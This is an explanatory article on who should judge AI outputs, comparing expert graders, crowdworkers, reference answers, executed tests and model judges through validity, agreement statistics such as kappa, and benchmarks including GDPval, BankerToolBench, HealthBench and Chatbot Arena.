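# Who should judge AI outputs: experts, crowdworkers, reference answers, executed tests or AI models

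## What a judge does and how judges are compared

An AI evaluation gives an AI system a task and scores its output. Developers use the scores to decide whether a new version improves on the last, and buyers use them to choose between products. The judge is whoever or whatever assigns the score. Most judges are one of five kinds. Expert judges are people with professional competence in the task, such as doctors who grade medical answers. Crowdworkers need no such expertise; evaluators recruit them through an online platform and pay them per task or per hour, and ordinary users of a product sometimes fill the same role. A reference answer is a stored answer that evaluators treat as correct and compare outputs with. An execution-based judge is a program that runs the output, or inspects its effects, and returns pass or fail. A model judge is an AI model prompted or trained to score outputs.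 People also call it an autograder or "LLM-as-a-judge", because the model is usually a large language model (LLM).

In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

All five kinds of judge could assess the following example. A hospital clerk asks a language model for a short function that removes duplicate patient records, with a two-sentence explanation. The model writes a function that keeps the first record for each combination of name and date of birth and drops the rest. It explains that the function matches patients by name and date of birth, and that it keeps one record per patient, so nothing is lost. The code runs but has a serious flaw, because two different people can share a name and date of birth, and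 the function will delete one of their records. Even for true duplicates, the claim that nothing is lost is wrong, because the dropped record may contain a newer note about an allergy.

A hospital data specialist would probably catch both problems, because people in that job have seen them before. But by reading alone, a specialist can easily miss problems that depend on the data. For example, if two clinics enter birth dates in different formats, real duplicates go undetected.

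A crowdworker who cannot read code would mostly judge whether the explanation is clear, is two sentences long and answers the request. Those criteria are fair, because the clerk has to understand the answer too. But the crowdworker cannot check the promise that nothing is lost, and may well give the answer a high mark because it is worded confidently.

Suppose the evaluators' reference answer is a function that matches patients by hospital number, with an explanation. Software measures how closely the model's output resembles this answer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) explains that the most popular measures count the words and short runs of words that two texts share, while newer ones compare numerical representations of the texts. Both can reward surface similarity at the expense of meaning. For example, "keeps the newest record" and "keeps the oldest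 record" differ by only one word, while a correct function with a different structure may look nothing like the stored one.

An execution-based judge would run the function on ten invented records, three of them repeats, and check that it returns seven. It does, so the function passes. This confirms that the function works on those ten records, which reading the code cannot do. The test doesn't assess the explanation, and it misses the flaw if no two of the invented patients share both a name and a birth date.

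A model judge can read the code and the explanation together and return a score with reasons. A strong current model might well point out the shared-birthday problem. But unless it has tools to run the code, it relies on reading, as the specialist does. It can also give a different score when the same prompt is run again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists this variability among the weaknesses of model judges, along with the need to calibrate them against human graders.

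Evaluators often mix judges. The guide sorts them into three families (code-based, model-based and human). Its usual approach to coding tasks combines tests for correctness with a model judge for overall code quality. The five kinds of judge also overlap. For example, a model judge may use a reference answer when scoring.

### Construct, validity and reliability

Which judge was right about the function depends on what the hospital wanted to know. The quality that an evaluation sets out to measure is called the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a four-level scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. The first level is a background concept, which includes everything people might mean by a term such as "good code". Evaluators narrow this to a precise definition, such as "leaves exactly one complete record for every patient".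 They then choose a scoring procedure, such as the ten-record test, which produces the scores. Something can go wrong at each step. In the example, the procedure doesn't match the definition, because it tests ten convenient records instead of covering every patient.

Validity is the degree to which a judge's scores reflect the construct. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel judgements of the same output agree. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, systematic error damages validity by pushing scores in the same direction each time, while random error damages reliability by scattering them.

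The ten-record test shows that a judge can be perfectly reliable without being valid. It would return "pass" on every one of a thousand runs, but if the construct is "safe to use on the hospital's patient list", all thousand verdicts are wrong. Similarly, two crowdworkers who both like a confident tone will agree about the explanation, and both will have passed a false promise. Artstein and Poesio's survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), compares such judges to two witnesses who share a prejudice and whose accounts match but are wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) likewise write of model judges that "reliability is not validity".

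Unreliability is still a problem in itself. If two specialists keep reaching opposite verdicts on the same function, at least one of them is wrong or the instructions are unclear, which is why Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity. Unreliability is also easier to fix than invalidity. Averaging the scores of a panel, a group of judges who score the same items, cancels much of the random error, though it doesn't remove any error the judges share.

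Validity has no single test, so evaluators collect several kinds of evidence for it. One is content validity, which means that the task covers every important part of the construct; the ten records do not. Another is whether scores rise and fall with other measures of the same thing, and not with measures of different things. A correctness score that rises whenever the explanation is better written fails the second condition. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on construct validity in language-model benchmarks, lists both kinds of evidence. Evaluators can also check whether functions with high scores cause fewer lost records once the hospital uses them. A hospital would probably care most about this evidence, although it becomes available last.

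A judge's validity depends on the construct being measured. If the construct is "a clerk can follow the explanation", clerks are better judges than the data specialist, and the ten-record test is irrelevant.

### Scoring formats and the two errors

In pointwise judging, a judge scores one output by itself, for example as pass or fail or on a scale from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two outputs. Chehbouni and colleagues add listwise judging, in which the judge assesses several outputs at once.

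In pairwise judging, the judge picks the better of two outputs without having to decide what a score of 3 means or apply it consistently from day to day. The result doesn't show how good either output is, so one of two functions still wins even if both delete real patients' records. Pointwise scores rate each output's quality, but they depend on how strict the judge is. A judge who sees two outputs side by side may also shift both scores because of the contrast, a risk that Raina and colleagues note in their own design.

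A rubric is a written list of criteria and score levels that a judge applies. Experts, crowdworkers and model judges can all use one. For the patient function, it might have four items: the code runs without error, it leaves one record where name and birth date repeat, it never merges two different people, and the explanation fits in two sentences. The model's answer meets three of the four. Whether it passes depends on the scoring rule, which is separate from the judge's skill at assessing code. Anthropic describes schemes in which the combined score must reach a threshold, schemes in which every item must pass, and mixtures of the two. With equal weights and a threshold of 70%, the function passes with 75%. If every item must pass, it fails. The stricter rule is surely right for a hospital, because a good explanation doesn't make up for deleting a patient's record.

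Wording also matters, because judges can interpret "handles duplicates well" in different ways, while "never merges two different people" leaves much less room for interpretation. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two domain experts should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a task.

A judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts can make two kinds of error. A false accept is a bad output that the judge passes, as the ten-record test did. A false reject is a good output that the judge fails, as a word-by-word comparison may do with a correct function written differently from the reference. Anthropic gives an example of a false reject from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to put it, but the tests check only one location, a working script can fail. On a flight-booking problem, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found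 a loophole in the airline's policy and so failed the evaluation as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. Whether that counts as a false reject depends on whether the construct is serving the customer or following the airline's intentions.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a judge tends to accept bad outputs or reject good ones. For example, a judge that passes every function in a set of 90 good and 10 bad ones is 90% accurate, even though it catches none of the bad ones.

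### Measuring agreement

To count false accepts and false rejects, evaluators need to know which outputs really were good, and often nobody does. McHugh, in *Interrater reliability: the kappa statistic* (2012), quotes a remark by the statistician Jacob Cohen that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments". What evaluators can do is give the same outputs to two judges and see how often the verdicts match. Suppose two judges mark 100 answers with these results:

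| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A passes** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Judge A fails** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 passes and 10 fails, so raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that agreement would arise even if neither judge had read the answers. Each judge passes 80% and fails 20%. If both handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass an answer with probability 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa, written κ, subtracts it:

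κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

The highest possible agreement above chance was 0.32, and the judges reached 0.12, which gives a kappa of 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The same calculation can measure how consistently one judge marks the same answers twice.

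Whether 0.375 is good enough depends partly on convention. A common scale labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair". McHugh, with health research in mind, finds that scale too generous and calls anything below 0.60 inadequate. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only a hundred answers. McHugh's formula gives a standard error of 0.125, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, or from "none to slight" to the bottom of "substantial" on the common scale.

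The correction for chance matters because raw agreement depends on more than the judges' care. Two judges who guess evenly between two categories will agree half the time, and with three categories they will agree a third of the time. Uneven use of the categories has a larger effect. If each judge passes 95% of answers, they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so two such judges who agree on 90 answers out of 100 get a kappa of about −0.05. This can be unfair to judges who worked carefully on a batch of mostly good answers. As Raina and colleagues explain, when nearly all ratings are at one end of the scale, there is little room for agreement beyond chance. McHugh adds that kappa treats chance agreement as the result of guessing, though trained judges may guess very little, and recommends that researchers calculate both kappa and raw agreement. Neither figure shows which judge was right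 about a disputed answer.

Basic kappa compares only two judges and counts every disagreement as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of judges, even when some scores are missing, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On the 100 answers above, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. The two can differ more on a scale from 1 to 5, where disagreements vary in size. If evaluators measure distance by squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Evaluators have to choose the distance measure themselves, and Artstein and Poesio warn that different choices give different values of alpha for the same data.

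A correlation coefficient measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. If one judge gives four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judges never agree on a score. Correlation may be enough for ranking AI systems, but it can mislead badly when an evaluator must decide whether an output meets a fixed standard, because the lenient judge will pass outputs that the strict one fails.

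### Where the advocates part

People who accept all of these definitions can still disagree about which judge to use. They disagree about whether agreement with people shows that a judge is valid, since people can share a mistake, and about how much an AI system's score or rank would change with a different judge. They also disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on many cheap judgements or a few expensive ones, because the cost of a judgement varies by orders of magnitude. Finally, they disagree about whether a judge can still tell good outputs from bad once the systems it scores are better than it is at the task.

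## The case for expert judges

People hire accountants, lawyers and bankers for work that they can't easily check. A client who receives a company valuation in a spreadsheet can see whether it looks tidy and answers the question. But suppose the spreadsheet's author typed the growth rate into forty cells instead of linking them to one assumption. The totals are correct only until someone changes the assumption. The client probably won't notice, but another valuer would find the problem in minutes.

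In professional work, a good output is one that a competent practitioner would accept, and often only someone who could have done the work can see its errors of substance. Much of the standard is also unwritten. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade investment-banking work, but still drew on expert knowledge by giving the model a document of the frameworks and standards that bankers learn in training.

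### Expert grading in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert judges on a large scale. The OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and film editing. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, and most tasks come with reference files. Experts graded AI models on a public subset of 220 tasks.

The experts who wrote the tasks for OpenAI needed at least four years in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants were accepted. These figures don't cover the graders, who were additional experts OpenAI brought in from each occupation.

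A grader received the request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. The headline score is how often a model's deliverable beat or tied with one by a human professional. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours of expert time, though graders were presumably faster on tasks they had already seen.

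Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original *GDPval* paper, winning or tying on 47.6% of its deliverables. A 2026 conference poster on the benchmark reports roughly 74% for the top model.

The comparisons were only partly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged. The paper notes that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognised a model could have favoured it or marked it down, and nobody knows how often that happened.

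Patwardhan and colleagues coded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their verdicts, so opposite preferences count as 0 and a tie paired with a preference counts as 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%. Coin tosses would give 50%, so the experts agreed well beyond chance but far from perfectly. They argue that chance-corrected measures are less applicable because the verdicts form an ordered scale, but Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance, works on ordered scales and would have made the result easier to compare with other studies.

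OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on its GPT-5 model, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. That exceeds the 50% expected from a coin toss by about three quarters as much as the experts' agreement with each other does. The grader agreed with the experts less often on the outputs of capable OpenAI models, where favouritism towards its own model family would show up. It also had no internet access, could run only Python and handled non-speech audio poorly, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. The paper still recommends human experts as graders.

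In a follow-up check, other experts rated GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's. In 23% of ratings, they reversed the original verdict and preferred the model's work. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and about 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic". So a single expert's verdict is not very reliable, and a practitioner might still accept a deliverable that loses to a professional's.

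### From grading outputs to writing criteria

Few evaluators can repeat thousands of hours of grading for every new model. Several benchmarks in use in 2026 have experts write grading criteria in advance, which a model or a program then applies.

For BankerToolBench, the most detailed example, Lau and colleagues worked with 502 current and former investment bankers to build 100 tasks that take a banker five hours on average. Contributors had to pass an assessment and complete training in rubric writing. An average rubric has 150 pass-or-fail criteria, each weighted from 1 ("nice to have") to 10 ("critical"), and an output's score is the weighted percentage of criteria it meets. A model judge opens the spreadsheets and slides and checks each criterion. Its verdicts matched the bankers' 88.2% of the time, while the bankers matched one another 84.6% of the time.

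The bankers still had to say what score was good enough, because even an output that scores above 95 can be unfit to send to a client. Separately from the rubrics, the researchers asked bankers how close each output was to something they would send to their boss. The bankers rated none "sendable as-is". The researchers then chose a passing score that corresponded to outputs needing at most light edits. The best model in that April 2026 study, GPT-5.4, reached it on 16% of tasks.

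Medical evaluation has moved the same way. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each of 525 cases, and PhysicianBench, which combines rubrics with programs that inspect the patient record after an AI agent has worked on it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now ranks new models on GDPval's 220 tasks without human graders. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes pairwise comparison by a panel of judges.

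Experts agree more often when they check written criteria. Raters in *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, agreed on 99.8% of criteria, compared with 70.8% agreement among GDPval's experts under the same formula. Agreement was higher largely because the questions were narrower. MKA's raters checked things like computed values and required fields, while GDPval's graders had to weigh a whole deliverable.

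Some of the disagreement moves from grading to writing the rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two experts given the same case and solution materials wrote rubrics that differed by 3.6 criteria on average. A benchmark can hide this disagreement if it publishes one rubric per task and reports near-perfect agreement on applying it.

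### Quality control for expert judges

Quality control starts with credentials for the exact task. A cardiologist may not be an expert on skin disease. Evidence that a close match improves grading is limited, however. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met set criteria. Physicians who graded within their own specialty disagreed no less than those who graded outside it. But the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, so they could have missed a real effect. Until someone runs a better test, matching credentials to the task seems a sensible precaution.

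The next step is calibration, in which the graders score the same examples, compare their marks and discuss the differences before the real grading begins. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three psychiatrists a 90-minute calibration session that covered every rating scale and included practice on examples outside the main set. Calibration also tests the instructions. The protocol in *EnterpriseVal* (2026) uses a measure in a deployment decision only if agreement between graders reaches a kappa of 0.6. Below that, the evaluators revise the rubric rather than the AI system.

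Blinding should hide both the source of an output and the other graders' marks. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) went further than GDPval in hiding the source. The researchers removed the vendors' names, formatted both answers identically and randomised which one appeared first. This removes many visual clues, but not habits of phrasing. Identical formatting would suit GDPval poorly, because layout is part of what a client pays for in a slide deck.

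At least two experts should then mark each output separately. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), two of four audiologists scored each simulated consultation, and the researchers fixed the assignments in advance so that every rater saw a balanced mix of AI and human work. Otherwise, one strict rater could have lowered the scores of whichever side they saw more often. Two marks can reveal a disagreement but can't settle it, and about 94% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders, so most splits there were one against one.

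Written justifications help evaluators interpret the marks. OpenAI grouped the GDPval experts' reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often for not following instructions. A win rate alone would not have shown this difference, which matters to a buyer who can fix formatting but can't check calculations.

The last step is adjudication, in which another expert settles the disagreements. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts worked through 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, to set a standard for judging an AI system. They agreed directly on 65.2% of the items. Adjudication settled another 28.6%, and the researchers excluded the remaining 6.2%.

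#### What adjudication does to independence

Two experts who mark an output separately give two pieces of evidence. If they disagree and a third expert settles the dispute, the dataset contains one verdict, which reflects the adjudicator's view as much as anyone's. That verdict also isn't independent of the original marks if the adjudicator has seen them and the reasons for them. Evaluators therefore need to calculate agreement from the original marks. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, does this well. It reports agreement before adjudication, states that adjudication examined 110 differing entries and changed 17 of the primary annotations, and discloses that the second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results.

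Adjudicators can also be unreliable, and evaluators rarely check. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical chatbot answers, observes that adjudication usually happens once and counts as final. The study sent some passages to two adjudicators to see whether they agreed. Adjudicators labelled errors far more often than the first annotators did, partly because the first annotators read everything the chatbots produced while the adjudicators read a selection. An adjudicator who expects problems may find more of them, so it would help to include some undisputed outputs in the selection.

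Discussion weakens independence earlier in the process. *FactPICO* (2024) had its evaluators, who checked plain-language summaries of medical evidence, discuss their disagreements and then re-mark the same documents. Higher agreement on those documents could mean only that the evaluators remembered the discussion, so they also marked 15 documents they had not discussed. Agreement was high there too, which is good evidence that they had learned a common rule, but it doesn't show that the rule was right. Calibration can also lead evaluators to share a mistake, which is a reason to calibrate them on what the criteria mean rather than on which outputs deserve to pass.

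### Why experts disagree

Expert judges still disagree a good deal even under careful procedures, and how much they disagree depends heavily on the question. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of research papers. They agreed fairly often on whether a point was correct and much less often on how significant it was.

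| Source | What the experts judged | Raw agreement | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Whether an output meets an objective criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 (kappa for several judges) |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | Whether a reviewer's point is correct | 85.8% | 0.28 (kappa) |
| Lau and colleagues | Whether a banking output meets a rubric criterion | 84.6% | 0.69 to 0.82 (kappa) |
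| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which deliverable is better | 70.8% | not reported |
| *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | How significant a reviewer's point is, on three levels | 59.9% | 0.31 (kappa) |

The bankers and the scientists judging correctness have almost the same raw agreement but very different kappas, probably because the scientists considered most points correct, which lowers kappa.

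Agreement also varies by field. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha between experts was 0.75 on sepsis and 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. Outside medicine, the three graders of German tax-law answers in *SteuerLLM* (2026) also varied substantially, and one correlated only weakly with the other two.

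One explanation is that specialists belong to different schools of thought. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another asked whether a response would keep the person engaged and seeking help, and the third stressed cultural context.

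Agreement was worst on the "boundaries" scale, which measured how clearly a response acknowledged the AI's limits. The psychiatrist who stressed culture gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. The safety-minded psychiatrist was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In 96% of the cases where the safety-minded psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2, so the average was a 3, which reflected neither psychiatrist's judgment.

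Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging experts' ratings erases principled differences. But with only three psychiatrists, it is hard to separate schools of thought from individual temperament, and the HealthBench data suggest otherwise. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, but that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. That share would be much larger if some physicians were consistently strict and others consistently lenient.

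The HealthBench and psychiatrist results are compatible. The 2.4% of variation explained by the physician reflects only consistent strictness or leniency. If a physician's school of thought mattered only in some cases, its effect would fall within the 82% that neither the physician nor the criterion explained. The tasks also differed: the HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to set criteria, while the psychiatrists used five-point scales for broad qualities such as empathy. Schools probably matter most when a rubric leaves a question of values open. If an evaluator replaced "boundaries" with "does the response say that it comes from an AI?", the psychiatrists would presumably give the same answer. Someone would still have to decide whether a response must say so, but that decision would be explicit rather than hidden in an average.

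Defenders of expert judges reply that disagreement partly reflects the task itself. The HealthBench data give this some support. Where a separate group of physicians had found missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's message, graders split on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty. So a split often means that the evaluators should add the missing details to the task. In 39.2% of the myeloma study's adjudicated cases, the two experts had given interchangeable answers, which means that the item had more than one right answer. Only 8.4% involved a clinically significant disagreement.

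Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in HealthBench disagreement, so this reply is only a partial answer. Some of the rest is surely inconsistency. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their earlier verdict on borderline breast biopsies only 53% of the time. In software, maintainers re-approved only 68% of human-written patches. Evaluators can estimate this inconsistency by mixing a few outputs that an expert has already graded into the same expert's work some weeks later. This takes little effort and would show how many disagreements are worth interpreting.

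### Professional taste and the user's interest

Even when experts agree, their shared taste may differ from the user's. In GDPval, GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. Claude came first overall, but a user who mainly needs correct figures might well have ranked GPT-5 above it.

OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt, mostly about layout, with instructions to convert its documents to images and look for defects. Its win rate rose by five percentage points. Not all of that gain reflects the judges' taste, because the prompt also included instructions to check correctness, and over half of the original PDFs had contained stray black squares, which any client would dislike. Still, a model can win more often with expert judges without knowing anything more about the profession.

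The question experts are asked can lead them to judge from a professional's point of view. The bankers in BankerToolBench said whether they would send the work to their boss. That is a realistic standard for a junior banker, but a client might care more about whether the advice turns out to be sound.

Evidence from outside grading could help, but there is little so far. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of its models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 types of department. With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. Usage is also an imperfect measure of benefit, since people can use a tool more without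 getting better work from it.

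## The case for crowdworkers and ordinary users

Most people who ask a chatbot a question want an answer they can understand and use, and they know better than anyone whether they got one. If a housing charity wants to know which of two explanations of a rental contract tenants find clearer, it should ask tenants rather than a lawyer.

Tenants are much easier to recruit than lawyers, so the charity can ask fifty of them. Any one tenant may be tired, careless or unusual, but across fifty their individual quirks largely cancel out. Some advocates of crowdsourcing go further and claim that enough non-experts can replace an expert.

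Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested that claim in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for small payments. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines for emotions such as anger and joy. A single worker's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert. Averaging several workers' ratings closed this gap. It took four workers on average to match one expert, but the number varied a lot by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger and nine for surprise, while even ten didn't match an expert on fear.

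The workers sometimes corrected the experts. When they labelled the meaning of "president" in 177 passages, their majority disagreed with the expert label only once, and the expert label was wrong. But these were short, everyday texts, so the results don't show that four non-experts can replace a tax lawyer.

### Combining the labels

The simplest way to combine several workers' labels is a majority vote. If each worker is right about 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if a confident false claim fools most readers, so that each worker is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and adding more workers lowers accuracy further.

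The size of the crowdworkers' majority also helps predict an expert's verdict. In *Small but Mighty*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) had three crowdworkers and an expert check 64 attempts to split long sentences into shorter ones. They estimated that the expert would call an attempt correct in more than about 80% of cases when all three workers did, and in less than about 10% when none did. An evaluator could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and send only the split ones to an expert.

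A majority vote gives careful and careless workers equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the right labels and each worker's error rates together, without an answer key. It can start from the majority vote, measure how often each worker departs from it, and then recalculate the labels with more weight on the accurate workers. It repeats these steps until the labels settle.

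Snow and colleagues adapted the idea by measuring workers' accuracy on items that experts had already labelled. In the simplest version, for yes-or-no questions, a worker with accuracy *a* gets this weight:

weight = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

A worker who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The first worker outvotes five like the second, whose weights add up to 2.03. A worker who guesses gets zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no". Snow and colleagues used a fuller version that keeps separate error rates for each label, which also corrects for workers who pass nearly everything. It raised accuracy over simple voting by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

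Both versions assume that workers make their mistakes independently. If most workers share a misconception, Dawid and Skene's method may treat it as correct and give less weight to the few who noticed the problem. Items with known answers protect against this if some of them contain the same kind of mistake.

### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena is the best-known system that uses ordinary users as judges. A visitor enters any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and either votes for one or chooses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The designers chose pairwise voting because getting thousands of strangers to apply the same rubric is difficult. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total at over three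 million votes. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be AI hobbyists and researchers, who may not represent the general public.

The Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a single score, written ξ. The scores determine the probability that one model beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Software finds the scores that best fit all the votes. Suppose model A wins 75 of 100 votes against model B. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Putting 1.10 into the formula gives back A's win rate of 0.75. Only the difference between scores matters, so B's score can be set to zero. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) describes a scale on which a gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. On that scale, A would lead B by 191 points.

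The formula can also predict results for pairs of models that nobody has compared directly. If B beats a third model, C, by the same 3 to 1, then A should beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. This lets the Arena rank dozens of models without collecting many votes on every pair.

The prediction can fail because one score can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites a finding that Arena votes violate the single-score assumption overall. When Chiang and colleagues used a model judge on 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat the open model Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about game programming but only 53% about film recommendations, so people who use models for different tasks could reasonably want different rankings.

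Pairwise votes do have the advantage of being steadier over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. In the fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters, tracked by network address, became harsher. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

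An evaluator who compares acceptability ratings from different years could therefore mistake rising standards for a worse product. Chen and colleagues recommend including unchanged models in every round to measure the shift. When they estimated the shift from other models' results and corrected for it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. The correction isn't appropriate if a company wants to know whether users would accept an answer today, since that depends on their current, stricter standard.

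### Where crowds and experts disagree

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 Arena comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. These experts didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they checked facts with a search engine. Arena users agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

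Users picked the same overall winner as the experts but by a smaller margin. GPT-4-Turbo beat the weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time with users, and 87% and 89% of the time with the two experts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these win rates correspond to a lead of about 250 points with users and 330 to 370 with experts. If users miss factual errors, a leaderboard based on their votes will understate the advantage of a more accurate model.

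Earlier research also found that crowds judge form better than content. *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo suggesting that people who give a single overall rating tend to undervalue factual accuracy. This is unsurprising, because readers notice clumsy writing immediately but have to look up a date to find out that it's wrong. Gienapp and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which answers are based on documents from a search engine. They asked crowdworkers separate questions, such as which answer was easier to follow and which covered more of the topic, but left out factual correctness because checking it would have meant comparing each answer closely with its sources.

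Experts can also miss what matters to users. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. Three communication specialists, all co-authors of the study, and a group of crowdworkers rated the conversations on 21 components of empathy. Median agreement, measured by a kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was 0.58 between experts but 0.33 between experts and the crowd.

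Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, the supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more.

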